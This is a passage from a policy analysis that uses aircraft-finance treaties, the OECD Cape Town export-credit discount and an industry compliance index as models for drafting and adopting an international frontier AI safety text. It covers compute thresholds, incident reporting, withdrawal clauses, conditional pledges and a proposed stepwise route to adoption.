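If a treaty's terms are optional, every government might choose the weakest ones. Exporting countries reduced that risk by offering cheaper credit to airlines in states that chose the strong terms.

When a government agency guarantees a loan so that a foreign airline can buy, say, a Boeing or an Airbus, it charges a premium for the risk that the airline won't repay. Eleven participants, including the United States, the European Union, Brazil and Canada, have agreed on minimum premiums so that they do not undercut one another. This is a "gentlemen's agreement", as the OECD's *Aircraft specific rules* calls it, rather than a treaty. Staff at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, administer the rules. Since 2011 the agreement has allowed a reduction of up to 10% in the minimum premium for airlines in countries on its "Cape Town List".

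Take an airline rated B+, which is a fairly risky borrower, that wants a guaranteed 12-year loan of $50 million. In the rates for July 2024, from the OECD's *2011 ASU* (2024), its minimum premium was 9.11% of the loan if it paid up front:

$50,000,000 × 9.11% = $4,555,000

The full Cape Town discount reduces that by a tenth, or $455,500, leaving a premium of about $4.1 million. The table shows the same calculation for a safer and a riskier airline.

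| Airline's credit rating | Minimum premium | Cost on a $50 million loan | Largest discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBB- or better | 6.06% | $3,030,000 | $303,000 |
| B+ | 9.11% | $4,555,000 | $455,500 |
| CCC | 13.32% | $6,660,000 | $666,000 |

The discount is worth most to the weakest borrowers, which are often in the countries whose courts worry financiers most. But even for the CCC-rated airline it is only 1.3% of the loan, a small reward compared with the access to AI models that OpenAI's proposed forum would offer. It also applies only to loans with government support. Private lenders and lessors, which arrange much of the industry's finance, decide for themselves whether to charge less. So for many governments, the hope of better private terms was probably the larger attraction.

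The discount also guides governments' choice of options, because the OECD's *Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026) lists the declarations that qualify. A state must accept Alternative A in full, with a waiting period of no more than 60 days. It must also accept the export authorisation and the parties' right to choose which country's law governs their contract. Finally, it must either let creditors act without a court's permission or promise court orders within 10 days for possession of the aircraft and 30 days for its sale or lease.

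The state must put the declarations into its national law as well as file them. At least one law firm must complete a questionnaire on how the treaty works in that state, including whether local courts have ever refused to enforce it. The firm must also disclose any stake in deals that would get the discount. Latvia's airlines have qualified for the discount since June 2022, according to transport.lv's *Cape Town discount for aircraft export credit financing transactions*.

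A state can also lose its place. Any government that supports aircraft exports can propose removing it, and the removal takes effect if no participant objects within 20 working days. If one objects, the participants have up to 30 more working days to agree. If they don't, the chairman makes a recommendation that they must accept. The process needs no court, and few treaties have a penalty that works as quickly. Loans already paid out keep their old premium.

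### An industry group that grades governments

UNIDROIT says AWG has "driven" the protocol's implementation. The group, which now has 50 members, gives governments model legislation and helps them write the declarations that earn the discount. It can also call on a network of more than 300 law firms. Twice a year it updates an index that scores how well each state complies.

The Aviation Working Group's *CTC Compliance Index Methodology* (2020) gives the formula:

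Score = 5(A + B) + 2.5(C + D + E + F)

Factor A measures whether national law fully implements the treaty and gives it priority over conflicting laws. Factor B measures what courts and officials have done in real cases. Each counts twice as much as any of the other four factors, which include eligibility for the export-credit discount. AWG can then adjust the result to reflect particular court cases or official actions. BusinessNow.mt reported that Malta scored 95 in one update and only Canada scored higher.

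Jeffrey Wool holds positions across much of this system. According to *Jeffrey Wool*, a profile from Cambridge University's Lauterpacht Centre for International Law, he chaired the group that first drafted the protocol, is responsible for the index and is a senior adviser to UNIDROIT. He also chairs the registry's advisory board and is AWG's secretary general. He may well know more about the treaty than anybody else, but a government that thinks its score is unfair is arguing with someone who helped write the rule and now works for the creditors.

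### India's Go First case

India joined the treaty in 2008 and accepted Alternative A with a waiting period of two months, but it did not make that promise binding in domestic law. Its 2016 insolvency code froze an insolvent company's property, with no exception for aircraft, and overrode any conflicting law.

When Jet Airways collapsed in 2019, some lessors got their aircraft out before the insolvency tribunal took up the case, according to *The Cape Town Convention Meets The IBC* (2026), an article by the Indian law firm Maheshwari & Co. Lessors to the airline Go First had much less time, because the airline itself filed for insolvency on 2 May 2023 and the tribunal accepted the case eight days later. The official in charge of the insolvency refused to return the leased aircraft because he considered them essential to the business. More than 50 aircraft sat idle, and the lessors could not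 recover them for nearly a year, even though they held export authorisations meant to prevent such delays.

On 3 October 2023, the government exempted aircraft from the freeze. Within days AWG announced that India's score was likely to rise, Lokmat Times (2023) reported. AWG raised the score only in November 2024, from 50 to 61, according to AZB & Partners' *Cape Town Convention Compliance* (2024). A and B each rose from 2 to 3, which accounts for ten of the eleven points.

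The Protection of Interests in Aircraft Objects Act then made the treaty part of Indian law on 1 May 2025, 17 years after India joined. Detailed rules followed on 30 January 2026. According to Allen & Gledhill (2026), AWG and foreign lessors had objected to the draft because it created a parallel national register and gave more claims priority over theirs. AWG has published a paper on how to interpret the Act, and it later raised India's rating again, according to Whalesbook's *India's Aviation Risk Rating Upgraded Post-Go First Default*.

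Creditors still face some obstacles in India. They must notify the aviation regulator of a default before they can act, and they must pay certain charges that build up after that notice. India also has no register for engines, so lessors risk legal trouble when they try to recover spare engines, according to Aviation Week's *MRO Memo*.

It is hard to say how much the index contributed to the new law. The grounded aircraft would have alarmed lessors even without the index, and Indian airlines depend on those lessors for most of their fleets. The score probably helped because officials could see from it what to fix and got public credit when they did.

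The law can also do harm that the index does not measure. An airline without aircraft is very hard to rescue, so a strict two-month limit can hurt its employees, passengers and other creditors. The official who kept Go First's fleet broke India's promise to lessors, but he was trying to save the airline.

### Russia's refusal to return aircraft

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU banned the supply of aircraft to Russian airlines and gave lessors until 28 March to end their existing leases. Although Russia was a party to the Cape Town treaty, it passed a law in March that let its airlines put foreign-owned aircraft on the Russian register and keep flying them. More than 400 aircraft, worth roughly $10 billion, stayed in the country.

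This was an unusual test, because sanctions had ended the leases and most of the airlines had not defaulted, but the lessors still could not get their aircraft back. Neither AWG's index nor the export-credit discount gave them any leverage, since an airline that is not allowed to buy the aircraft cannot benefit from a lower premium. The European Commission put 21 Russian airlines on its safety blacklist, Travel Tomorrow reported, but sanctions had already closed EU airspace to them. Lessors eventually recovered some of their money through settlements with the Russian side and claims on their own insurance, and in 2025 a London court ruled that several of them could collect under their war-risk cover.

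India gave way because it wanted foreign lessors to keep doing business there, whereas Russia had already lost them. The treaty's incentives work on governments that expect to need credit soon. A frontier AI text that relied on similar incentives would probably be weak in a serious conflict too, when a government would be most tempted to break it.

### Whose claims the treaty protects

In normal times nearly everyone who had to agree to the treaty gained from it. Airlines got cheaper credit, financiers got better security, and exporting countries sold aircraft. A state that joined gave up some control over its bankruptcy courts, but this rarely mattered until an airline failed. Breaches were also easy to see, because the lessor would still be without its aircraft after the waiting period ended.

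Frontier AI rules would mainly restrain the companies that help write them, so those companies would have different incentives from AWG's. AWG had good reason to ask for a short, exact deadline, because its members would be the ones waiting to get their aircraft back. An AI developer that helps define when it must stop training a model has a reason to prefer loose wording, and several developers' own safety frameworks are loosely worded.

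It also changes who will pay for monitoring. AWG's members fund the scoring of states because they lose money when a state breaks its commitments. In AI, outside groups such as the Future of Life Institute score the companies, but these groups have no discount to take away. A developer that follows the rules has some interest in catching a rival that doesn't, since the rival could otherwise get ahead. But it can't see inside the rival's lab, and it may not want inspectors looking closely at its own.

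Some clauses in a frontier AI framework could work as the aircraft rules do. Governments might promise to accept one another's safety tests or to keep developers' data confidential. Developers would notice at once if a government broke either promise, and they would gladly pay someone to track compliance. But if only developers paid for monitoring, governments would face steady pressure to keep those promises, while the companies' own safety duties might get much less attention.

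## How the cases compare, and how a frontier AI text could be drafted and adopted

Three of the nine attempts to turn an industry's text into public rules have so far produced binding law. Treaties took over the compensation schemes of tanker owners and airlines, governments adopted a treaty that aircraft manufacturers had helped to draft, and American states wrote much of the Seoul pledge into law. The other six are looser or more recent, and most offered governments little in return for joining.

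| Case | Who drafted it | First signers | What a state gains by joining | From text to adoption by states | Checks on compliance | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul pledge, 2024 | Host governments, drawing on company practice | 16 companies | A working practice to copy into law | 16 months to California's law | None in the pledge; regulators under the later laws | Most Chinese developers |
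| SAFA, 2026 | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Nobody yet | Ready-made standards, if it launches | Not adopted | Certified auditors, as planned | Meta and many open-model developers |
| White House accord, 2026 | Mark Zuckerberg, with Jensen Huang and officials | Six companies and President Trump | Nothing | No law and no other state | An auditor that each company hires | Microsoft, Amazon and all foreign developers |
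| OpenAI's forum, 2026 | OpenAI | Nobody yet | Access to frontier models | Not adopted | Audits in member countries | The US government so far; China |
| 2026 Paris Call | France, as host | Six governments, ten companies, four civil society groups | A say in common test methods | Same day, without legal force | Outside evaluation "where appropriate" | United States, China, Britain, Google, Meta |
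| Chinese pledge, 2024 | An industry alliance close to the government | 17 Chinese companies | Nothing, for foreign states | No dedicated AI law after two years | CAICT asks for reports | Moonshot; foreign developers |
| 2018 Paris Call | France and Microsoft | 51 governments and over 300 others | Diplomatic credit | 21 months from Microsoft's proposal, without legal force | None | Russia and China; the United States until 2021 |
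| Oil spills and air travel | Oil companies; airlines | Seven oil companies; 12 airlines | Compensation for victims at little public cost | About six years (oil) and eight (air) to a treaty in force | Insurers, then courts | The United States, from the oil treaties |
| Aircraft finance | An intergovernmental body, with manufacturers and financiers | States | Cheaper credit for airlines | Ten years from the industry's draft to a treaty in force | An industry index and an export-credit list | Over half the world's states |

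In both cases that ended in treaties, governments got a financial benefit from joining. Coastal states got compensation for spills, and countries with airlines got cheaper loans. California needed no such reward, because a legislature can regulate its own market without other governments joining. But a reward is not enough by itself. OpenAI's forum would offer a larger one than either treaty and still has no members, because the US government would have to withhold models from outsiders and has shown no wish to do so. Nine cases are too few to settle the matter, and the treaties have had decades to attract members, while the oldest AI text in the table is two and a half years old.

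Which states are missing also matters. The oil treaties can work without the United States because a tanker's owner is liable in the country whose coast a spill pollutes. A frontier AI treaty without the United States would leave out the laboratories where most of the testing and containment has to happen.

### Companies first, law first or a joint signature

Tanker owners, airlines and the Seoul signatories all made promises before the law required them to. Because they acted early, victims of oil spills had cover years before the treaties provided it, and California's legislators saw that safety frameworks were workable. But companies that write the first rules also choose what to leave out, as the first tanker scheme did with fishermen's losses. A tolerable voluntary scheme can also reduce the pressure on governments to act, as the airlines' 1966 agreement seems to have done.

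Because the EU passed its AI Act before the code, Meta's refusal to sign the code did the EU little harm. But passing the law first was slow, and more than two years went by between the final vote and the day the AI Office could first fine a developer. It also requires a market too important for developers to leave. If Chile passed the same act, a lab might stop selling there. The aircraft treaty also began with governments, but the intergovernmental body that opened the project let industry write much of the draft. It still took 13 years to get from Canada's proposal to an agreed text.

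A joint signature is the quickest route. The White House accord went from a dinner conversation to six signatures in about a week. The 2026 Paris Call also included government promises, such as clearer liability, that a company text could not have contained. However, every signatory has to accept the wording. In 2018, for example, Microsoft's proposed ban on backdoors became a general wish for more secure products.

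The best approach for a frontier AI text is probably to overlap the first two orders, with companies drafting the technical parts while at least one government with a large market prepares a law that will use them. The coming law would give companies a reason to write clauses they can defend in public, and the draft would give legislators technical details they would otherwise have to guess. A joint signature could then bring in countries that have no such law ready.

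### Three designs written for governments

Researchers have drafted international rules in far more detail than any company has. The most complete text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The United States and China would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks. MIRI believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone.

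The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Since California's law starts at 10²⁶, the ban would cover every model that California regulates and many smaller ones. Owners would have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored facilities. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council that governs the treaty.

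Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a similar limit on computing and asks when governments should relax or end it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a slower sequence that starts with national rules, then adds an international agency to harmonise and monitor them, and then an agreement that only countries with certified rules may import the newest AI chips. He also proposes that the United States and its allies eventually train the largest models together.

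All three plans are written for states, and their aims would not carry over to companies. A lab is unlikely to sign a text that bans its next product. Scher and colleagues would also let members attack a data centre as a last resort, which no text for companies could authorise. Belfield's plan was based partly on federal AI safety requirements that a later executive order revoked, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* records. But drafting each plan meant solving problems that a text for companies would also raise, such as how to change a threshold quickly and how a member leaves.

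### Which models and which duties

Belfield defends computing power as the trigger for regulation because governments often learn what a model can do only after training, when somebody could already steal it. The threshold would rise over time so that it caught only a few frontier systems. Scher and colleagues worry about the opposite problem. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would need far fewer in four years:

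10²⁶ ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations

A computing-power threshold has to rise over time if it is meant to catch only the most advanced models, but fall if it is meant to catch dangerous ones. If the text doesn't state which purpose the threshold serves, the number chosen will serve neither. One solution is to use computing power only to decide who must notify a regulator and run tests. Heavier duties would then depend on the test results, however little computing power the model took. Companies already use capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, so this would not be new to them. Finke objects that nobody has yet specified capability levels that a determined developer could not game.

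The counting rules matter as much as the limit itself. Scher and colleagues would count operations both in the developer's number format and as the equivalent in a standard format, then use the higher total, so that a developer couldn't lower its count by switching formats. They also set a separate limit on further training of existing models. Without one, a lab could keep improving a model that predates the agreement.

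A legislature can copy a duty only if it is clear who must do what, and by when. The request in the White House accord, as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, is only "that any issues are remediated". Under the MIRI treaty, by contrast, a government would have to acknowledge another member's concern within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the Executive Council ordered an inspection, the government would have to open the site within 24 hours.

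A clause for companies could be just as exact. It might read: "A developer shall report a serious incident to the authority of every affected country within 72 hours of learning of it, including incidents during training and testing." This wording is illustrative, though the 72-hour limit comes from New York's law. "Every affected country" would have covered the Medicare breach, and "training and testing" would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. A parliament could adopt the sentence almost unchanged, although an annex would have to define "serious".

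Governments would need precise duties as well. For example, the whistleblower channels in the 2026 Paris Call need rules that protect the people who use them. Scher and colleagues would forbid retaliation, including dismissal and visa cancellation, void any contract term that stops someone from reporting a violation, and offer whistleblowers asylum. A frontier AI text could leave out asylum and keep the rule on contracts, which would help an engineer who is afraid to report a violation because of her confidentiality agreement.

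### Annexes and recognition

Treaties are hard to amend. Scher and colleagues note that states have never amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, or the Outer Space Treaty. Numbers that need to change with the technology therefore belong in an annex with its own, faster amendment procedure.

In the MIRI draft, a technical body would manage these details. Its director-general could change the computing thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could block approval. This is a good way to handle an emergency, because nobody has to trust the director-general for longer than a month. It is less attractive to countries outside the council, which would have to obey new limits without a vote.

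Weighting votes by money could have much the same effect. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working draft from a research organisation, proposes that governments jointly fund the development of AI that can do nearly all human work. The United States would provide 52% of the investment and hold 52% of the voting equity. Most decisions would need a simple majority, and major ones would need two-thirds. The United States could therefore pass any ordinary decision alone and block any major one, because the other members together would hold at most 48%.

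For a text open to many states, it would be fairer to give each government one vote on changes to the annexes and require two-thirds approval. A government that objected within, say, 60 days could keep applying the old number. Developers could propose changes and publish their reasons, but they should not make them, because they could then rewrite their own legal duties.

The text would also have to connect national rules that already differ. Belfield points out that companies won't want to supply slightly different information in a dozen ways. An international body could certify that a country's rules are good enough, roughly as happens in international aviation, or it could inspect companies and data centres itself. Belfield prefers an agency that can inspect but describes the two as ends of a spectrum. Certifying countries is easier to start with, since the EU and several American states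 already have regulators who can inspect.

Governments should recognize compliance with each other's rules one duty at a time. The EU and New York both require incident reports, so each could accept a report in the same format even though their deadlines differ. But New York has no equivalent of the EU's rule that a company must find a model's risks acceptable before proceeding, so compliance in New York should not count as compliance with that rule.

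The danger is that developers would choose the country with the weakest recognised rules, which Belfield calls a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. A text can limit this by having governments accept each other's test evidence but decide for themselves whether to allow a model. The French authorities, for example, would accept a Canadian test report without repeating the test, but could still keep the model off the French market because of the results.

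### Who could join, and when the text would take effect

The MIRI draft begins with two countries, and MIRI expects the rest to follow, but none of the fifteen articles in its *Summary* covers how they would join or how many must ratify before the treaty takes effect. A text that starts with companies must cover both, because states would be joining something others had designed.

MIRI has written separately about how to attract members. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses, and richer members would share the costs of poorer ones. Non-members would lose access to advanced chips, and members might ban their AI services. One reason for such bans is that firms outside the agreement could undercut firms inside it, and the firms inside would then lobby their governments against joining. Companies that sign a frontier AI text could face the same competition,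 so a company's signature does not guarantee that it will later support ratification.

Belfield relies on chips because they become obsolete within a few years, so a country that lost access would soon fall behind. The plan has some serious drawbacks. Governments might resent a division between countries that are allowed to have the technology and those that aren't, as many have resented the nuclear treaty. The threat of losing access is also weaker against China, the country it matters most for, now that Chinese companies are building their own chips.

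Forethought would treat outsiders more generously. A country that agreed not to train very large models and didn't attack members would count as "in good standing". It would get cheap, restricted access to the project's models and a small share of the profits without joining. This would be an excellent deal for Sierra Leone, which would give up nothing it planned to do. Sierra Leone would also lose most of its reason to ratify, though a safety agreement may not need its ratification if no developer works there.

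Whether governments should wait for China to join depends on what the text requires. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one with China, because the US and China are rivals, China objects to the chip controls and the US fears espionage. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A group without China can share incident reports and recognise each other's tests without losing much, but it can't sustain a burdensome limit on development for long.

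Companies cannot accede to a treaty, so they would need another way to commit to its terms. A developer could file a signed acceptance with its national regulator, and the treaty would oblige the developer's government to enforce it.

The conditions for entry into force should also distinguish between light and burdensome duties. The Council of Europe's convention needs five ratifications and the aircraft protocol needed eight. Under either rule, a frontier AI treaty could enter into force even if no country with a frontier developer had joined. Requiring the developers' home countries to ratify would fix that but would give the United States a veto. It would be better to let the chapters on reporting and recognition take effect after a few ratifications, and the burdensome safeguards only once the home countries of most covered developers had joined.

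American states use a similar condition in an agreement about presidential elections. As *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes, each state promises its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only if enough other states make the same promise. Developers could make similar conditional promises before any treaty exists.

### A pledge that binds only when enough developers sign

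In this invented example, five developers are each deciding whether to install a safeguard that costs $600 million, mostly in delays. Each safeguard makes an industry-wide disaster less likely, which is worth $200 million to each of the five, including the developer that pays for it. The table shows one developer's net gain or loss.

| Other developers with the safeguard | It installs the safeguard | It skips the safeguard |
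|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$400 million | $0 |
| 1 | −$200 million | $200 million |
| 2 | $0 | $400 million |
| 3 | $200 million | $600 million |
| 4 | $400 million | $800 million |

Each developer is $400 million better off skipping the safeguard, whatever the others do. Five developers that each follow their own interest will therefore all skip it and gain nothing, although each would have gained $400 million if all had installed it. An ordinary pledge doesn't help, because the first to sign takes on a cost with no assurance that the others will do the same.

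Now suppose the pledge binds nobody until all five developers have signed, so a developer that signs early risks nothing. The last to sign chooses between $400 million with the pledge and $0 without it, so it signs too. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* points out that conditional commitments can overcome a prisoner's dilemma where unconditional ones cannot. Economists call this kind of pledge an assurance contract, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives the crowdfunding site Kickstarter as an example. The same paper suggests that AI agents running companies could one day promise not to build systems beyond certain capabilities without enough safeguards, if others did the same.

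The required number of signatures is hard to choose. If four are enough, the four signers get $200 million each and the fifth developer gets $800 million without signing, so every developer would prefer to be the fifth. If the pledge needs all five, nobody can free-ride, but any one of them can block it.

Suppose the fifth developer doesn't believe in the danger and so sees no value in the safeguard. Under the rule of five, signing would cost it $600 million, so it refuses and the pledge never takes effect. Under the rule of four, the others could go ahead, but the fifth would release its models sooner and might take $300 million of business from each of them. Each signer would then have:

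$800 million − $600 million − $300 million = −$100 million

That is worse than having no pledge, so the fourth developer won't sign. One outsider has defeated both versions.

A government could fix the pledge by requiring everyone who sells in its market to adopt the safeguard. If it relied on a fine instead, the fine would have to exceed $1.8 billion, the sum of the $600 million the outsider saves and the $1.2 billion it takes from its four rivals. California's fines are too small to make a difference. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in turnover is $1.5 billion, which would fall $300 million short, though the EU can also restrict access to its market.

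The condition also does not make developers keep the pledge once it binds. A signer that secretly dropped its safeguard would raise its gain from $400 million to $800 million, so the pledge needs the kind of outside checks that rivals find hard to accept. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models an AI race in which a commitment stands only when all parties agree to it. Either the partner who kept the deal or an outside institution such as the EU can punish a breach. Players who never commit can take risks without being punished.

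Finally, making the pledge conditional does not remove the antitrust risk, so it would be safer for a government or foundation to write it.

### Giving way to law, and leaving

A company pledge should specify when it ends. The 2023 White House commitments that Wang and colleagues checked were to last until regulations covered the same issues, while the 2026 accord mentions codification only as a possibility. The 2023 wording is better but still loose, because a weak law on testing would cover the same issue as a strict promise to test, and so could end that promise.

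A safer clause would end each promise separately in each country, when a law at least as strict takes effect there. The tanker schemes, by contrast, ended everywhere in 1997, although dozens of states had not yet joined the treaties that replaced them. Forethought's draft is explicitly interim and requires a permanent arrangement within five years of the technology's arrival or by 2045, whichever comes first. For a frontier AI pledge, a limit of two or three years would be more useful, after which its members would have to renew it in public or explain why they hadn't.

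The designs for states differ most on leaving. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that lasts indefinitely. A member could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender its large chip clusters or make them unusable. Finke proposes a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties can't agree on those conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

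Finke gets the figure of four months by imagining that a country outside the agreement suddenly obtains enough chips to catch up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would not include a right to withdraw.

That reasoning suits a state but would be too lenient for a company. A large training run can take as little as three months, so a developer could give notice, prepare in secret and start training soon after its duties ended. A twelve-month notice period would be better for developers, and the duties would still apply to any model whose training began before that period ended. A state facing a real external threat could keep the shorter period.

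One departure can cause others. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* observes that when one lab weakens its standards, its rivals have a market reason to follow. In the example with five developers, a single exit could leave the other four with a loss of $100 million each. If their duties lapsed automatically, any one member could end the pledge for everyone, but if the duties stayed in force, the most careful developers would bear the cost. A reasonable compromise is to keep the duties in place for 90 days while the remaining members and their governments decide what to do.

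Relaxing a limit because the danger has passed requires a different test. Finke surveyed treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. The possible tests all have weaknesses. A fixed date is easy to verify, but its arrival is little evidence that AI has become safer, and developers could spend the final year preparing to race. A period without accidents is also easy to check, but it is weak evidence about the safety of more powerful models that nobody has been allowed to build, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an accident. An expert council might judge the danger more accurately, but governments may not accept its answer.

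Finke would therefore let the new organisation propose the conditions and require the parties to agree to them. This is also sensible for a frontier AI text, as long as developers can give evidence but not vote, since they would gain most from an early end.

### A possible route from the labs to accession

The steps below are one way to put these clauses in order. The right-hand column lists the obstacles from the nine cases that seem most likely to stop each step.

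| Step | What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A working group of labs writes a severity scale for incidents and a common format for test results | Antitrust law, if the group strays into limits on pace; Meta's dislike of industry-wide coordination |
| 2 | Government testing institutes revise the draft, CAICT comments on it, and everyone discloses who wrote which clause | CAISI's shortage of staff and authority; American companies' fear of dealing with Chinese bodies |
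| 3 | Developers sign. Reporting duties bind at once, and costly safeguards bind when enough have signed | A large developer that refuses, as Meta did with the EU's code; verbs as weak as those in the White House accord |
| 4 | A few governments with large markets write the duties into law and accept one another's evidence | A federal law that overrides the American states; lobbying; trade threats against the EU |
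| 5 | A named body publishes each developer's results for a year | The lack of any such body, as after Seoul; companies that label their results sensitive |
| 6 | Governments negotiate a treaty with a short core, annexes and optional chapters | President Trump's rejection of global control; wording that gets softer with each new signatory, as in 2018 |
| 7 | The first chapters enter into force | Slow ratification, as with the Council of Europe's convention |
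| 8 | Other states accede | Too little to gain; a free Chinese model that is good enough |

Scher and colleagues also outline a path, which they call hypothetical, but it starts with heads of state. The United States and China would first make a joint declaration and share some information, then warn each other before major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. Belfield begins with government institutes that test the same models and gradually agree on testing methods. Both proposals put the exchange of information before restrictions, as does the table. The main advantage of starting with labs is that they can take the first step without waiting for a summit.

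The third step is probably the most fragile, because it requires competitors to make a real sacrifice. The sixth depends on the White House, which has so far refused anything of the kind. If the sixth step fails, the earlier work would still be useful, since the EU, Australia and several American states could enforce the same reporting duties and share their evidence without a treaty. Countries such as Chile would then have no vote on the rules but could copy them.

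The last steps may not happen soon. Belfield points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, did not have its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s. But governments could adopt some parts before the treaty is finished. The United States and China, for example, could be using the severity scale soon after the second step, while diplomats were still negotiating the sixth.
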